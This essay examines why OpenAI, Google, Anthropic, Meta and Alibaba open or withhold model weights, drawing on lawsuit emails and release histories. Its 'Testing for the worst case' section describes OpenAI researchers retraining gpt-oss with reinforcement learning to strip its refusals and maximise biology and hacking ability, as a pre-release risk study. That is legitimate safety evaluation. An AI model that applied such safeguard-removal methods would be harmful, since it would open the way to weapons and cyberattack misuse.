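Most of what outsiders know about how these companies discuss openness in private comes from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed against OpenAI and Altman in 2024. Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and was one of its main early donors, claimed that they had abandoned the mission he had paid for, which in his view included making open-source technology. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, quote his complaint that OpenAI had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest investor.

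OpenAI replied by publishing some of Musk's own emails. In January 2026, a few months before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of messages and testimony, and Heath (2026) picked out the highlights in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Most people have seen only a selection, though, because OpenAI published emails that helped its defence, Musk's lawyers used ones that helped their case, and journalists quoted the liveliest lines.

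### Before OpenAI had anything to sell

OpenAI's founders were planning to restrict dangerous releases before they announced the organisation. In October 2015 Altman suggested that he and Musk start a Safety Board, which would hold the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The next month, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. This is the closest example in the record of March and Olsen's logic of appropriateness, because Altman wanted the rule to be part of a researcher's job. However, it was only a plan, and Musk's reply was about the corporate structure.

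In public, OpenAI's founders promoted openness. On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Musk that he had seen Musk, Altman and others praise open-source AI in interviews. Hassabis warned that openness wouldn't solve the safety problem and might be very dangerous, and he linked to a blog post that made this argument. Musk forwarded the message to Altman and two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

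*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages, includes Sutskever's full answer. He considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI very quickly becomes far more capable than people. If that can happen, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. So as OpenAI got closer to building advanced AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He thought the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, not that OpenAI had to share the science. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

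In March 2024, OpenAI quoted the exchange to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source its most advanced AI (OpenAI, 2024). The quotation in the body of the post ends in an ellipsis, which omits Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI was competing for researchers with much richer companies. A few weeks before the exchange, Musk had told Altman that attracting talent was "the whole point" of the launch announcement, and Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the entire team.

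The email is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders had a safety argument for secrecy long before secrecy could protect any sales. OpenAI was three weeks old and had no product. The only self-interested reason Sutskever gave was a reason to be open, the opposite of what one would expect on the commercial view. But Sutskever was worried about a sudden takeoff, while Amodei's current case rests on hackers and pandemics. Sutskever was also writing about scientific results in general and didn't mention weights.

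The founders also thought about money a little earlier than they now tend to recall. Altman says in *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Stratechery, 2025) that they "literally had no idea we were ever going to become a company". But Musk wrote in November 2015 that the lab should eventually aim to bring in more than it spent, and Brockman told him in May 2016 that OpenAI might generate revenue one day. These were distant possibilities, and they are a weak explanation for Sutskever's email.

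What the founders said in public differed less from what they said in private than it seems. In March 2016, a fact-checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer, which Musk approved, saying that this was the best approach for now but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. They were therefore willing to tell a magazine that openness might end for safety reasons, though Brockman's answer didn't mention recruitment.

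A competitive argument for secrecy appears two years later, after OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars a year for computing. In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had left to work for Musk at Tesla, wrote that OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google on its current funding. If it kept publishing its research, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale. Musk forwarded the note to Sutskever and Brockman and told them Karpathy was right.

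When OpenAI predicted in its Charter that April that it would publish less for safety reasons, it had no product to protect. But it had a rival, and two of its leaders had recently read an explanation of how openness helped that rival. This weakens the case for the Charter's sincerity only somewhat, because Sutskever had made the safety argument two years before Karpathy made the competitive one, and Karpathy proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, not that it stop publishing.

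### Selling GPT-3

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API in June 2020 without releasing the weights. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the model. First, selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used them, whereas small businesses could use an API. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or cutting off access, so the company felt an API was "inherently safer".

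Although the models' size is a good reason to offer an API, it is a poor reason to withhold the weights. OpenAI could have offered the API and also released the weights, which would have benefited any university or hosting company with enough hardware to run them. When OpenAI (2024) described the decision to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), it repeated the reasons about revenue and misuse but didn't mention size.

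OpenAI put money first on its list, which a company trying to pass off a commercial decision as a moral one is unlikely to have done. Its private messages from that year fit the list but are blunter. In September, Musk complained publicly about OpenAI licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft. The next month, Altman texted him that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get them with the least compromise. OpenAI had publicly said it needed revenue to pursue its mission, whereas Altman's text said it needed the money to keep up with a particular competitor. Altman probably saw no conflict between the two reasons, since he had told Musk in 2015 that it would be good for someone other than Google to build advanced AI first.

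Altman also mentioned that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 to use in its own products. This is consistent with the argument about misuse, because giving one company a copy under contract is very different from posting it online. But it also shows that OpenAI was willing to provide a copy of the model when someone paid enough.

OpenAI also acted on its worries about misuse. It started with a private test version, admitted only approved customers, and reviewed every application before it could go live. It was especially wary of tools that would let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. These rules must have reduced sales somewhat in the short run, but a purely commercial seller might also have adopted them to protect a new product from scandal. Revenue and concern about misuse both favoured an API in 2020, so the decision doesn't show which OpenAI would have put first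 if they had conflicted.

### Openness as a weapon

Two years later, OpenAI's leaders were worried about Stability AI, which was attracting programmers by publishing its models. On October 1, 2022, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He said this would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public through the lawsuit.

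A start-up seeking investors' money to build a model like GPT-3 would have to explain who would pay for it, which would be difficult if OpenAI were giving one away. OpenAI itself would have lost little, because it would have been giving away the equivalent of a two-year-old product while keeping a far better one in reserve. Altman recalled in the Stratechery interview that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022, and that the GPT-3 API had found a solid market only among people who produced marketing copy.

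The release inequality given earlier includes goodwill and new customers as gains from publishing. Altman's email adds another gain, which is that competitors raise less money. This gain can be large even if the release earns no goodwill, and it is largest when the published model is just good enough to make a newcomer's first product worthless.

Altman doesn't mention danger in the passage Willison quotes, and the more natural reading is that he wanted fewer competitors. Someone worried about the spread of powerful models might also want fewer companies building and publishing them. But releasing a GPT-3-level model to discourage others from releasing one doesn't reduce the number of people who have it. The plan would make the world safer only if the companies that lost funding because of it would otherwise have published something more dangerous, which Altman may have believed.

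Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, texted about open source that year. In the lines Heath published, Sutskever was uneasy that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Murati wanted to get OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible and set standards for them. But she wrote that rushing out a model in a couple of weeks at any cost, because Stability was about to release a similar one openly, was "not in line at all with my motivations".

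They disagreed more about whether to aim at one rival than about whether competition mattered. Murati listed "maintaining lead, reducing competition" among the long-term benefits of reaching more developers. Neither mentions misuse in these few lines, but not much can be inferred from that. The rest of the conversation may have covered it, and two people who both thought a GPT-3-level model was harmless would have had little reason to bring it up.

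Sutskever's position is more surprising because he had written the safety argument in 2016. He could consistently hold both views if he thought only more advanced AI was dangerous. Still, the 2022 messages undermine one piece of evidence for a shared norm. Brooks saw an "unspoken consensus" to open only models behind the frontier, but Altman's plan would have produced the same pattern, and his stated purpose was to hold back competitors.

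OpenAI doesn't seem to have carried out the plan. It launched ChatGPT the next month, and in March 2024 it gave the NTIA examples of its open releases, naming a speech recognition model and one that links images with text, but no such language model. The email is therefore better evidence of how Altman reasoned about openness, and of what he thought would persuade his board, than of what OpenAI did.

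### Competition first, safety later

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's weights. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also omits the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI promised to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

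Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told Vincent that week in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop, and many others wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become the more important reason as models became capable of great harm, and thought it would be obvious within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise. He also told Fortune (2023) that the company was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment".

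Sutskever's answer is the best single piece of public evidence for the commercial view. He had good reason to put safety first, since it sounds better and he plainly cared about it, but he told two reporters that competition came first. However, they were asking why OpenAI hadn't disclosed technical details. The safety case for hiding a model's size is much weaker than the case for withholding its weights, because nobody can run a model just by knowing how big it is. He might have ranked the reasons differently if they had asked only about weights, though the weights were also worth more to a competitor than anything else OpenAI was hiding.

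Sutskever also told Vincent that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with his 2016 email, which defended sharing everything as a temporary strategy. The interview makes it sound as if OpenAI had changed its mind, rather than made a change he had already expected in 2016. Sutskever may have meant only that the founders' public enthusiasm for openness had gone too far.

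Companies may also have reasons for secrecy that they would rather not state. Vincent reports that some people suspected OpenAI of hiding its training data to avoid copyright lawsuits. Sutskever said that training data is technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the model's size, but he didn't reply when asked whether the data definitely contained no pirated material. This matters more for withholding data than for withholding weights.

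A year later, safety was still not the obvious reason for withholding weights. In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI wrote that even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky". It had tested whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat and found no significant marginal risk. It defended keeping its flagship weights closed on more modest grounds. Together with Microsoft, it had caught state-linked hackers using its models and cut off their access, which it could not have done if they had been running their own copies.

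That benefit is real, but if OpenAI believed its own ratings in 2024, publishing GPT-4's weights would have added fairly little harm and lost the company a very large amount of sales. Commercial interest probably explains more of the decision in those years than fear of catastrophe. A cautious company might still have withheld the weights in case its tests had missed something. OpenAI's 2024 assessment also can't be applied to the models of late 2026, which are far better at hacking.

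### What the court decided

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. His lawyer argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open-sourcing and safety after making a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. According to The Verge's trial coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, OpenAI's lawyer reminded Musk of the "Yup" email during his testimony and asked whether xAI, Musk's own AI company, had open-sourced its advanced Grok models. "No, but it will," Musk said.

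On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that Musk had three years to sue and that the verdict was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, made the final decision. She agreed with the jury and dismissed the claims. One of Musk's lawyers promised to appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

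The court never settled whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. The verdict is therefore not proof that OpenAI kept them, and the embarrassing emails are not a court finding that it broke them. Even a ruling on the merits would have revealed little about motive, since a company can keep a promise for selfish reasons or break one because it has come to think that keeping it would be dangerous.

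### Google's thinner record

Hassabis's 2016 email is the clearest private statement of a safety reason from Google's side, but he was writing to a competitor. Google already owned DeepMind, and OpenAI was trying to hire the same researchers, partly by promising openness. If OpenAI had taken his advice, it would have lost one of its main attractions. He may still have been sincere, and the argument he linked to came from a blogger with no laboratory to protect. However, it is harder to separate safety from commercial interest in his email than in Sutskever's.

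In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed-source AI was wrong. Brockman planned to reassure them that OpenAI had no objection to companies keeping things proprietary and making money. This is Brockman's account of what Google wanted, but if he was right, Google thought in 2016 that a norm of openness might force it to defend being closed.

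The best-known internal document from Google is a memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", which leaked in May 2023. In business, a moat is a lasting protection against competitors. The author, a Google engineer, argued that outside developers were improving small models cheaply and very fast after Meta's Llama leaked, and that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model when free ones were nearly as good. The engineer recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models and benefit from other people's work on them, as it had with Chrome and Android.

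Like Altman's email, the memo treats openness as a way to win a market. It is one employee's opinion, and it became famous partly because it was so critical of what Google was doing. Google started publishing its small Gemma models the following year, which fits the memo's advice, but the company could have had many other reasons. The memo shows that people inside Google discussed open weights in commercial terms, but not how the executives who kept Gemini closed made their decision.

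In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its own researchers to publish. Current and former staff described stricter vetting of papers and a six-month embargo on generative AI research that the company considered strategic. They said the aim was to protect Google's competitive position. DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its policy updates would preserve its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the field.

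Researchers build their careers on publications, so the people who complained to the newspaper weren't neutral. But the length of the embargo supports their account. Open models trail closed ones by about six months, so an embargo of that length protects a commercial lead well. It offers much less protection against a method that is dangerous in itself, unless defenders can use the time to prepare. The report concerns papers, and Google could delay those for commercial reasons but withhold weights out of caution. Still, a company that delays papers to stay ahead of its rivals would presumably also consider them when deciding whether to publish a flagship model.

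### Anthropic's missing record

Nobody has disclosed a comparable internal record from Anthropic. Outsiders have Amodei's public statements and the company's prospectus. He and his colleagues knew that critics, investors and officials would read both.

OpenAI's messages are public because a co-founder fell out with the company and sued, and Google's memo is public because someone leaked it. No one has seen Anthropic's executives discussing how to make it harder for rivals to raise money, but that doesn't show that Anthropic is more principled than OpenAI or that it has something to hide. Executives at almost any company with competitors will have written about them, and some of those messages would look bad in court. They will also have written things in private that make them look better than their critics expect, as Sutskever did in 2016.

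If Anthropic's internal discussions ever come out, the most useful ones will be about why it still withholds its oldest Claude models.

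## What changed when competition and business models changed

Private messages are available for only a few decisions, nearly all of them OpenAI's, but anyone can see what the companies did when their circumstances changed. The most useful changes for telling a shared norm from commercial interest are those that affected a company's business while its rivals' conduct and the danger of releasing weights stayed much the same. Few of the big events since 2025 meet that condition.

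### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, OpenAI could be expected to become somewhat more open whether its motive was commercial interest, concern about harm or adherence to a norm that was weakening. The same is true whenever a rival releases a strong model. (DeepSeek had never claimed to follow a norm of closed weights.) OpenAI's move toward openness is therefore weak evidence about its motive, though how it moved might be better evidence.

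On January 31, eleven days after R1 came out, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights and publishing some research. Altman replied that the company was discussing it and that "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*.

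Altman called keeping weights closed a historical mistake less than two weeks after a rival released its weights. People who think they are following a rule of responsible conduct don't usually disown it so quickly, so the remark is evidence against a strong norm of closed weights at OpenAI, or at least in Altman's mind. But he was speaking to an audience that likes open source, and about research papers as well as weights. Some of the colleagues who disagreed with him may have taken the rule seriously.

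On March 31, 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 "in the coming months" (Reuters, *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*, 2025). Industry insiders gave Fortune (2025) mostly commercial reasons for the change. They said that business customers wanted the flexibility of open models, and that OpenAI found a fully closed approach harder to justify as its lead shrank.

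OpenAI then postponed the model twice, the first time for reasons unrelated to danger. It had planned a release by the end of June, but Altman said the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing" and needed more time (Tech.co, *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*). On July 11, with the release due the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo). Aidan Clark, whom The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) describes as OpenAI's head of research, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI couldn't retire it later.

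OpenAI's safety researchers compared their model with Moonshot's Kimi K2 and with a Qwen model that came out later in July, so they must have run some of their tests after Altman announced the delay. His stated reason was therefore at least partly true. A sceptic might still suspect that OpenAI wanted time to catch up, because Moonshot published Kimi K2, a strong open model, on the day of the announcement. The delay lasted only about three weeks, so it shows some caution but not how much OpenAI would give up for it.

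OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, two days before GPT-5. Brockman told reporters that the company saw open models as "complementary" to its other products (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Before the release, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that OpenAI built the models only from publicly known components so that it could publish something useful without revealing its own inventions. OpenAI's model card is consistent with this, as it describes a standard mechanism that sends each token to 4 of 128 sub-networks.

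This fits the commercial explanation, which predicted a useful model that was weaker than the one on sale and contained no trade secrets. It also resembles the plan Altman put to his board in 2022. But a company that wanted to open only harmless models would have made much the same choice, since models well behind the frontier are usually less valuable and less dangerous.

Goldman reports that when OpenAI launched gpt-oss, it declined to publish performance comparisons with Chinese open models, saying that others could do the testing. Its safety researchers did compare gpt-oss with Chinese models, because strong rivals made the release look less dangerous, though in an advertisement they would also have made it look less impressive.

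### Testing for the worst case

Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, but an attacker can retrain a model before using it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) accounted for this when they simulated an attack on gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, able to do a lot of extra training but not to build such a model from scratch.

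OpenAI researchers started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. First they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Then they tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on public and internal datasets, including laboratory instructions in which o3, a closed OpenAI model, had planted errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

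In biology, they compared the retrained model with a version of o3 that didn't refuse and with three open models they hadn't retrained: DeepSeek R1-0528 (an update of R1), Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High level of danger. A model reaches that level in biology when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models |
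|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting protocols that aren't online | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

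SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its tests don't cover them. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss remained worse than human experts at debugging protocols.

The hacking training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, leaving it below o3's. No model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but not easily on a live system that someone is watching. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as running out of time or dropping a promising approach too soon.

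OpenAI explicitly considered marginal risk when deciding whether to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company wouldn't be able to intervene afterwards. They concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do with open models in biology but wouldn't advance the frontier significantly, and they write that these findings contributed to the decision to release the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports the possible new capability, while OpenAI's model card emphasises the limited advance, and both are fair readings of the same results.

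The researchers compared a retrained gpt-oss with rivals that nobody had retrained, which biased the comparison somewhat against release and probably overstated what the model would add. Other weaknesses favored release, because the researchers used small training sets and simple tools, and none of their hacking examples involved a real, previously unknown flaw. A well-funded attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

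The study is the best evidence in this episode that people at OpenAI cared about the harm itself. A company that only wanted to look careful could have just published refusal rates, as others had. But the results were good, so OpenAI never had to choose between the release and its own warnings. It did have a more dangerous system at the time, ChatGPT Agent, which it had treated as High in biology since July 2025. It didn't publish those weights, but commercial reasons would presumably have kept it from doing so anyway.

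Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk also has a flaw as a rule for a whole industry. Each developer can compare its model with the last one published and find that it adds little risk, but after enough releases these small increases make the best open model very dangerous. A shared norm with a fixed limit would prevent this, but the reasoning behind gpt-oss wouldn't, so Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

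### No general successor

OpenAI has followed gpt-oss only with specialised open models. If it decided purely by marginal risk, it would have become freer to publish a general-purpose successor during these sixteen months, because Chinese developers kept releasing models far stronger than gpt-oss. A norm of opening models that are behind the frontier would also have allowed one. Commercial interest better explains why none has appeared. In September 2026, the four strongest models in a ranking that Mozilla published were closed and the next four were open. To attract much attention, a new open model from OpenAI would have to compete with those four open models, and a free model that good would take customers from OpenAI's cheaper paid ones.

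There is also a reasonable safety explanation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI would have a good reason not to publish that model even if withholding it lost money. Astra's danger doesn't explain why OpenAI hasn't released something much weaker, but Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might eventually reach High. OpenAI may have tested a candidate for its next open model and found that it reached High. It may also just have been busy, since Altman had said from the start that open models weren't the top priority.

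### Gemma's size and its licence

R1 came out in January 2025, so it can't explain why Google began publishing weights with the first Gemma models in February 2024. The models' sizes suggest that R1 didn't change how much Google published afterwards either. The largest Gemma model had 7 billion parameters at first, 27 billion by June 2024, and still 27 billion in March 2025. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were publishing models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and later with more than a trillion.

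Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has none of the conditions in Google's earlier terms. Those terms listed forbidden uses, required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same rules, and reserved Google's right to restrict use. If Google had seen them as a safeguard, concern about harm would predict stricter terms as the models improved, not their removal. But a licence never offered much protection against someone willing to build a weapon.

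Google had a commercial reason for the change. It wanted people to build on Gemma, and the old terms made that harder. According to a commentary on the podcast site PodRocket, Alibaba's Qwen models had for years been the default choice at these sizes, and a good enough model from an American laboratory gets a lot of adoption if it comes with "a truly permissive license". A norm against releasing dangerous weights had little to do with the change, because nobody was arguing that models this small were too dangerous to publish.

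Google also faced more competition but kept Gemini closed. Mozilla reports that Google led weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on August 3, 2026. OpenRouter carries only part of the market, and a company can lose first place there and still earn far more by selling its best model than by giving it away. Google's decision is therefore consistent with commercial interest, caution or principle.

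### AlphaFold 3 and the drug business

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 is a better test because a change in the business came with a fairly modest change in the danger. AlphaFold models predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps biologists understand what the proteins do. DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. That November, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced Isomorphic Labs, a sister company to DeepMind that uses AI to discover drugs. Hassabis runs both. In January 2024, Isomorphic signed agreements with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis worth $82.5 million up front and potentially almost $3 billion in total.

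AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic developed together, appeared in *Nature* in May 2024 without its code. It can predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. Scientists could use it for free through a website, but only for non-commercial work and a limited number of times a day. They also had to choose from a fixed list of small molecules, so they couldn't test their own drug candidates.

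The limits on the website fit commercial interest much better than concern about misuse. If the concern had been misuse, we would expect limits aimed at dangerous biology and at people who might do harm, along with some account of the threat. Commercial interest would instead lead to limits on competing drug companies, and the website withheld the most useful feature for designing drugs. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told *Nature* at the time that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue its business.

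Hundreds of scientists protested to the journal, because a paper without code is hard to check. DeepMind soon promised to release the model to academics within six months. In November 2024 it published the code and began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, for non-commercial use only. The norm that visibly affected DeepMind's behaviour was therefore the old scientific norm of openness.

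Safety concerns may have played some part in the restriction. A model that covers more kinds of molecules could help someone design a harmful one. DeepMind said it had consulted more than 50 experts on questions including biosecurity, and an application form lets it turn people away. But the licence allows academics to use the model and excludes chemists at drug companies, though academics aren't obviously less likely to misuse it. Within days of the November release, researchers at MIT published Boltz-1, a similar model that anyone could use commercially. After that, DeepMind's restriction could do little to keep the ability from attackers, but it still stopped Isomorphic's competitors from using DeepMind's version for free.

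In January 2022, two months after Alphabet announced Isomorphic, DeepMind changed the licence on AlphaFold 2's weights to allow commercial use. This complicates the commercial account, because owning a drug business evidently didn't make DeepMind close everything. It became restrictive when it had a model directly useful for designing drugs and a sister company with customers for it. Isomorphic's business explains the delay better than danger does, but a protein model is very different from a chatbot, and Google may have different reasons for keeping Gemini closed.

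### Anthropic's constancy

Anthropic's practice didn't change. It published no weights after the release of R1, gpt-oss or Kimi K3, or after Meta's return to open models. In August 2026, Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* still listed Anthropic with OpenAI and Google among the companies that keep their most advanced models closed.

A social norm in Bicchieri's sense should weaken when enough others stop following it. Anthropic refused to publish even small models while OpenAI and Google did, which suggests that it isn't copying them. It could be following a stricter rule of its own that it would keep whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's admirers tend to read its record this way, and the record is consistent with that reading.

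Anthropic's continued withholding of weights is equally consistent with purely commercial motives. Google can hope that Gemma brings customers to its cloud, but Anthropic has no cloud, chips or advertising to sell, so it has little to gain from a free model. None of these shocks changed that. R1 and Kimi K3 may have reduced what Anthropic would lose by publishing an older model, but publishing would still be a net loss.

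Concern about harm explains part of the record. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That uncertainty is a reason to keep such a model closed, even without proof of danger, but it hardly applies to a Claude model from 2023. To learn more from Anthropic's behaviour, outsiders would need to see it in a business where open models were profitable, and it has never been in one.

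### Meta closes and reopens

Meta has released both open and closed models. It launched the open-weight Llama family in February 2023, which gave it influence among developers, but Nolan notes that rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark with closed weights. On August 10 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. It did so on October 15 with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on a high-end Apple desktop computer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the model, which held that position until Amazon released Ergo.

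If a norm had led Meta to close Muse Spark, Meta should have kept it closed for as long as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withheld their own best models, which they did throughout. If Meta was concerned about harm, it would reopen only when it had new evidence about the danger or when others had released something equally capable. If its motive was commercial, its policy would follow its attempts to sell access.

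Commercial interest is the best-supported explanation for why Meta closed its model weights and later reopened them. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the closed phase to Meta chasing Anthropic and OpenAI. It says Meta reversed course because running models had become expensive and businesses wanted more control over them. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, sees the reopening as a way to get Meta's AI onto computers and phones made by other companies. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes Zuckerberg's accompanying essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are interpretations by analysts and journalists who had not seen Meta's internal discussions.

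Patience points out that just five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model, Meta promised to open it. Meta can't have learned much about the model's danger in that time, so a change of mind about safety is unlikely to explain the promise. More likely, Meta had planned to sell access first and publish the weights later, or it saw a commercial opportunity and took it.

Safety did affect how Meta released the model. More than two months passed before the weights appeared. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. Meta also announced an independent governance structure for release decisions. Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights in late July, so releasing Meta's model probably added less danger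 than it would have in April. The level of danger may have determined whether Meta could publish the model, but it doesn't explain why Meta wanted to.

### Alibaba's largest models

Alibaba published many of its Qwen models for years but kept the largest ones closed and sold access to them through its cloud business. This pattern nearly matches the "unspoken consensus" that Brooks saw among American companies. But *Kimi K3*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says Chinese laboratories published weights because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco. A company can evidently decide to publish its smaller models and sell access to its largest without belonging to any circle of safety-minded laboratories, so the same pattern at OpenAI and Google is weaker evidence of a norm.

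In July 2026, within days of Kimi K3's launch, Alibaba announced it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba rents out computers, so the prediction about companies that sell complements fits this change reasonably well. Its closed flagship had also just lost much of its value, because customers would soon be able to download a better model from Moonshot.

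But other things changed in the same few days. Once Kimi K3's weights were public, releasing Qwen 3.8's would add little danger. If Alibaba had been reluctant to be the first Chinese company to publish weights at that level, that reason was gone too. Interconnects also reports that Xi Jinping committed China's AI industry to open source in a speech that week, so Alibaba may have been doing what its government wanted.

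### Which shifts separate the explanations

| Shift | Shared norm | Concern about harm | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss after R1 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| OpenAI publishes no general successor | Fits poorly | Fits only if a successor would be dangerous | Fits |
| Google drops Gemma's restrictions | Has little bearing | Fits poorly | Fits |
| DeepMind keeps AlphaFold 3 from companies | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits |
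| Anthropic changes nothing | Fits only as a strict rule of its own | Fits for recent models | Fits |
| Meta opens Muse Spark 1.2 | Fits poorly | Explains the checks, not the decision | Fits |
| Alibaba promises its largest model | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a profit motive can fit almost any outcome. A row is strong evidence only if the commercial explanation could have failed there. It could have failed if DeepMind had screened AlphaFold 3 applicants for biological risk and given drug companies access, or if Meta had waited for new evidence about the danger before promising the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In both cases, the company's business interests explained its actions better than the danger did.

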